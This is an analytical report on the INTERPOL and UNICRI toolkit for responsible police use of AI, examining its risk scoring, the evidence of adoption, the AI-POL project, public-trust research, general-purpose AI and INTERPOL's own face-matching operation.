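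The likelihood scale has a similar problem, because it uses phrases such as "exceptional circumstances" instead of frequencies. If a force runs 50,000 searches a year and one in 10,000 leads to a wrongful arrest, a wrongful arrest is very unlikely in any single search, and the score is 1 × 4 = 4. Over a year, the force should expect about five wrongful arrests, so at least one is almost certain, and the score is 5 × 4 = 20, an extreme risk. The team chooses the period in the first step, but INTERPOL and UNICRI don't tell it whether to count by search or by year.

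Multiplication can also give very different harms the same score. A likely but insignificant inconvenience scores 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a very unlikely wrongful arrest. The numbers rank harms, but there is no evidence that a severe harm is exactly four times as bad as an insignificant one.

The questionnaire has no rule for combining the 24 scores. In the workbook, the team lists the risks by level, which keeps the worst ones visible. But a force could still average the scores, and that could be badly misleading. If 23 risks scored 1 and one scored 25, the average would be 2, which would look like a low risk.

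The toolkit has no separate questions on good governance. INTERPOL and UNICRI explain that governance affects the other scores, since good records, for example, make it easier to discover bias early. This is true, but leaving out the questions means that poor record-keeping never appears as a separate risk, even though an outsider would need those records to check the team's scores. An outside audit could make up for this, but it is only one of the possible responses. The roadmap also recommends an oversight committee that is independent but set up within the force, and in a small force it may consist of one person.

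INTERPOL and UNICRI answer many such objections by saying that the toolkit does not stand alone. The risk questionnaire complements other assessments, such as those for data protection, cybersecurity and human rights, and does not replace them. They add in a note to the first question that police should not do anything unlawful, whatever the score. The workbook also leaves all legal duties in place, and its questions on lawfulness do not replace "a full and independent legal assessment".

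This is a good answer in countries where the law already requires such assessments and someone outside the police checks them, because a flawed score is then only one piece of evidence among several. In a country without these requirements, the questionnaire may be the only assessment a force carries out, and nobody outside the force has to see the result.

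## Has the work changed what police do?

Police can keep their completed questionnaires private, so outsiders need other evidence that the toolkit has changed anything. INTERPOL and UNICRI have published a great deal of guidance and trained many officers, both of which could count as evidence. But there is almost no public evidence that any named force has adopted the toolkit or that police practice has measurably changed.

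### From publication to practice

Publishing the guidance made it available to police, but does not show that they use it. One of the closest outside readings is *法執行機関の AI システム導入に向けた取組みと AI ガバナンス* ("Law enforcement's steps towards AI systems, and AI governance"), by seven Japanese academics and lawyers (Ema, Udagawa and colleagues, 2023). They consider the toolkit useful reference material, but so long and detailed that Japanese police would have to choose the parts that fit. Japan's prefectural forces can choose which systems to introduce, but the National Police Agency may develop a system for them, which makes it harder to assess the readiness of any one organisation. They suggest starting with the risk questions for a single system and leaving aside the assessment of whole organisations.

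Their paper also shows why police practice that matches the toolkit is weak evidence that the toolkit influenced it. An official who had led the agency's work on advanced technology concluded that AI should support human judgement, which agrees with the toolkit's principle of human autonomy, but he based this on the agency's own trials. One of the systems the agency tested, which ranks more than 400,000 reports of suspicious transactions a year, went into full operation in 2022, a year before the toolkit came out.

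UNICRI and INTERPOL scheduled a training workshop for 7 March 2024 in which participants would use the toolkit to find the legal, ethical and organisational problems in an invented scenario, according to the World Police Summit's *Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement* (2024). The largest training figures come from Northeastern University's *Law enforcement is learning how to use AI more ethically*, an undated article about Cansu Canca, an AI ethics expert at the university. It reports that "thousands of officers" have trained with the toolkit and that Canca led a session for 60 police chiefs in the United States.

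The university credits Canca with much of the thinking behind the toolkit, so it has an interest in presenting the training as a success. It does not explain who counted the officers, which forces they came from or how long they trained. An officer who attended a two-hour workshop would count the same toward the total as one who took a week-long course.

Canca begins by asking police whether they need AI at all. If officers then asked that question in their own forces, some forces should have changed or dropped a project. But in their public accounts, INTERPOL, UNICRI, the EU and Northeastern University do not name a force that did so, or one that adopted the toolkit or published a completed assessment. They also do not compare the number of false matches, complaints or anything else before and after.

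Forces may still be using the toolkit without any public record of it, because police publish little about their AI even where a standard form exists. The United Kingdom has such a form for public bodies, but police forces do not have to use it, and only two police records had appeared as of 2025, according to Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*. The public could not distinguish a force that had used the toolkit carefully but told nobody from one that had never opened it.

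### AI-POL in five countries

With AI-POL, the partners are trying to move from guidance to practice. The five participating countries are Brazil, India, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Oman, according to the EU Global Threats programme. The table compares the project's plans with what the EU and UNICRI say on their web pages has been done.

| Part of the project | Plan | Reported as done |
|---|---|---|
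| Leadership | Dialogues in the participating countries and training for senior officials | First workshop, held alongside the fifth Global Meeting |
| Readiness | Assessments of the agencies, followed by help with an AI strategy | Nothing yet |
| Public trust | A focus group, pilots with two agencies and a global campaign | Nothing yet |
| Counter-terrorism | National workshops and one global session | Nothing yet |
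| Guidance | One document on generative AI (software that produces text or images) and one on AI in counter-terrorism | Nothing yet |

More may have happened by late 2026 than these pages record. However, the "Results" on the EU's project page are targets. They include the statement that leaders in five agencies have "developed the required capacity", but the EU introduces them as what the project will achieve.

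Neither project page explains how the partners or the EU chose the countries. They might have invited governments to apply, or the EU might have picked countries that matter to its foreign policy. If the project took forces that were already keen on safeguards, good results in those five would be weak evidence of how it would work with forces that are not. The pages also don't name the two agencies for the public trust pilots.

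The readiness assessments could provide the first measurement of change. If each agency completed the questionnaire at the start and again before the project ends in late 2027, and published both results, outsiders could compare them. Someone independent would still need to check the answers, because officers who have attended the training know which answers earn points.

The trust pilots are harder to judge. UNICRI wants them to support dialogue and help make police AI "legitimate and socially accepted". The EU also hopes the agencies will learn to "dispel common myths and misconceptions". Some public fears are surely mistaken, but others are accurate, and if acceptance were the only measure, a pilot would be considered a success if people stopped worrying about a harmful system. A better test would be whether a force changed its plans after listening to the public.

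### UNICRI's research on public trust

UNICRI published its two reports on this subject without INTERPOL, although INTERPOL helped run the survey behind the earlier one.

UNICRI's *Not Just Another Tool* (2024) reports a survey of 670 people on six continents, conducted between November 2022 and June 2023. Half of them trusted both the police and AI systems, and trust in AI was higher than trust in the police. Respondents generally supported the use of AI to investigate serious crimes, but were wary of predictive policing and real-time decisions, mainly because they worried about privacy and discrimination. People who trusted their police were more willing to accept police use of AI.

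These results describe only the people who responded, not the world's population. The Deutscher Präventionstag, a German crime prevention congress, shared an announcement that described the project as a public survey. If anyone who saw such a notice could take part, people interested in policing or technology were probably overrepresented. If respondents were split evenly across continents, there would also be only about 112 from each, too few to compare regions reliably. Sheffield Hallam University consulted 10,114 people in the United Kingdom alone, and 61.3% of them supported police use of AI.

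The link between trust and acceptance is only a correlation. Trust in the police may make people accept AI, or some people may trust both institutions and technology more than others. A police force can't conclude from the survey that a publicity campaign would win support for its software.

According to the announcement, the survey was supposed to ensure that the toolkit reflected public concerns. But it closed in June 2023, the month the first edition appeared, so only early answers could have informed that edition, and the full results could not have been used until the 2024 revision.

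UNICRI's *Decoding Transparency* (2026) addresses a complaint from the survey that people did not know how their local police used AI. UNICRI did the research with BI Norwegian Business School, and the Norwegian Research Council funded it. The findings come mainly from 48 interviews with 52 experts in fields such as policing, human rights and communications, across five world regions. The interviewers asked about an imaginary system that monitors crowds while protecting people's privacy.

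UNICRI identifies four main obstacles to openness: police forces' internal culture, operational secrecy, vendor restrictions, and a lack of resources. It advises police to write transparency clauses into their contracts with vendors and to explain why when they can't disclose something. It also says they should inform the public before they introduce a system, in plain language for most people and with performance figures for experts. Because UNICRI considers information insufficient by itself, it wants police to consult communities early, especially groups that distrust them, to be willing to change course, and to explain why they reject a suggestion.

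This is more demanding than a campaign against myths, and a police force could adopt the clause on vendors immediately. But the interviews only record what experts believe would build trust, and do not test whether a force that follows the advice becomes more trusted or deserves more trust.

### Can voluntary guidance restrain the police?

INTERPOL and UNICRI have always presented the toolkit as voluntary. When they released it, they stated that national authorities "retain full autonomy over their AI journey". Their best defence is that a voluntary guide can reach countries that would never sign a treaty on police AI. A government could also choose to make the guide binding, for instance by refusing to pay for any system without a completed assessment.

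British experience suggests that few forces will do the difficult parts unprompted. Jorgensen and colleagues report that British guidance tells police to check whether a tool affects racial groups differently but gives little help with how to do so, and that forces rarely carry out or publish such evaluations. They discuss British guidance, not the INTERPOL and UNICRI toolkit, but the incentives are similar.

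The EU's AI Act is legally binding on police forces in the EU, whereas the toolkit is voluntary. The Act prohibits some police uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, which makes impact assessments, transparency and human oversight compulsory. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, critics consider its exceptions for law enforcement broad enough to permit many of the practices it is supposed to restrict. The Act also does not govern policing within any of the five AI-POL countries.

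A voluntary scheme can even do harm, because an abusive force could attend the workshops, fill in the forms privately, and then tell critics that it follows United Nations guidance on responsible AI. INTERPOL already faces complaints about its alerts, even though they are subject to binding data rules and a commission that reviews its files, both of which the toolkit lacks. A report by the European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA 2026) draws on its members' work for people affected by the alerts and covers delays, disclosure and the treatment of refugees.

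Leaving out forces with poor records would not stop them from buying AI, and it would deprive their more careful officers of arguments and training. Including them is therefore defensible, but it would be much easier to defend if the partners required the assessments to be published as a condition of taking part. Neither AI-POL project page mentions such a condition.

### Should some uses be off limits?

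The toolkit leaves each police force to decide whether to reject a system. Critics who want outright bans object that some uses are wrong however well police manage them. Jorgensen and colleagues gathered opinions on this at a British workshop with 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics. In small mixed groups, participants rated 13 uses of AI as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable.

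The groups rejected only three uses outright. All four groups that rated software for predicting whether a person will reoffend called it unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself, not to how well the software worked. Every group that rated live facial recognition or the prediction of crime hotspots, two of the most controversial uses, gave it a medium rating, which meant that police could use it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks.

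This gives some support to both sides. For most uses, the participants preferred conditions to a ban, as INTERPOL and UNICRI do. But a risk score cannot capture an objection to a system's whole purpose, because better accuracy lowers the score without addressing the objection. The organisers recruited mainly through the networks of a police programme against racism, and half the participants came from the police, so the workshop can't show what the wider public would accept. It does suggest that forces should bring in outsiders while an idea is still easy to drop.

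### One tool, any number of tasks

The toolkit works best for a system with one job, such as matching faces. General-purpose AI, which includes chatbots built on large language models, will attempt almost any task an officer can describe. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that this undermines most existing guidance for police. They list the toolkit among documents that treat general-purpose AI as "a minor variation on a familiar theme", but they do not examine the toolkit in detail.

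Their argument starts with ordinary police software. Developers training a face-matching system have to define a correct match, which lets them count errors and compare error rates between ethnic groups. But a witness statement has no single correct summary, and a summary can leave out the fact that matters even if every sentence in it is true. The wording can also be subtly biased, for example if the model describes people from one group as "aggressive" and people from another as "distressed". A chatbot's explanation of its answer can be fluent but have little to do with how it produced that answer.

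Human review is the usual safeguard, but to find what a summary left out, an officer has to read the original statement, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

The toolkit's risk questionnaire has the same difficulty. A team has to rate how likely a system is to produce inaccurate results, but officers may use the same chatbot to translate a letter and to sort reports of domestic violence. The team could complete a questionnaire for each task, but officers can invent a new task by typing a sentence, so the assessments would soon fall behind. The Japanese suggestion to begin with one system at a time would be sensible for face matching but wouldn't solve this problem.

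Relins and Birks want police to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed tests for specific police tasks, and an independent regulator to decide when the evidence is good enough. A complete pause goes further than their argument requires, because a force can check a transcript against the recording and count the wrong words. It has no comparable test for an assessment of how dangerous a suspect is, and their case is strongest for summaries, analysis and advice.

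INTERPOL and UNICRI have promised regular updates, and AI-POL will produce guidance on generative AI. The guidance will need to cover which tasks police can test, which they should not delegate, and what to do when the vendor changes the model.

### Does INTERPOL use its own toolkit?

INTERPOL runs AI systems itself, so it could set an example. It has called the toolkit a basis for all its future AI activities, which implies that the toolkit covers these systems, but this general commitment is not evidence that INTERPOL has assessed them.

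*INTERPOL In-house AI use cases* (Danjean, 2025), a presentation by the head of a laboratory at the Innovation Centre, presents the toolkit alongside several of these systems. One is AVA, an assistant based on a language model. Another is face matching, which INTERPOL performs at a member country's request. The software proposes ten candidates from the records it is allowed to search, and a human operator is involved. Danjean does not say in the slides that anyone used the toolkit to assess either system.

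In 2026 INTERPOL used face matching on a much larger scale. INTERPOL's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026) describes Operation Shams II, which brought 28 officers and experts from 11 countries to Tunis from 1 to 5 June. They extracted 108,076 facial images from material published by jihadist groups. They used AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision) and AI-written scripts to help collect the images and remove duplicates and poor pictures, which left 6,362 images for INTERPOL's Facial Recognition System. Iraqi officers supplied hundreds more from their own intelligence.

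The often repeated comparison of 126 matches with 108,076 faces is therefore misleading, because about 94% of those images never reached the face-matching stage. The 126 people are also suspected, not convicted, terrorists. The headline of Amir (2026), *Interpol uses AI to identify 126 terrorists by analyzing over 100,000 images*, omits the word "suspected" and so presents computer matches as accusations.

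INTERPOL says that trained officers and analysts reviewed the AI's output under INTERPOL's Rules on the Processing of Data. If the software had proposed ten candidates for each of the 6,362 images, as in the ordinary service, the reviewers would have had 63,620 comparisons to make, or about 450 per person per day for all 28 participants over five days. INTERPOL may have used a stricter threshold or continued the review afterwards, but outsiders can't judge how thorough the review was without knowing how many candidates the software proposed and how many matches were rejected.

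The data rules are a firmer safeguard than the toolkit because INTERPOL has to follow them, and it has begun to adapt them to AI. Its Committee on the Processing of Data adopted provisions on AI, with a definition of AI systems, on 17 December 2025, according to a scientific adviser to INTERPOL at the Politecnico di Torino. INTERPOL's *Resolution No. 6* (2025) describes the committee's role as reviewing and making recommendations, so the General Assembly, in which all member countries vote, may need to approve the provisions. INTERPOL (2026) highlights the 2026 General Assembly's resolutions against cybercrime and terrorism that use AI. It is unclear whether the delegates also approved the rules for INTERPOL's own AI.
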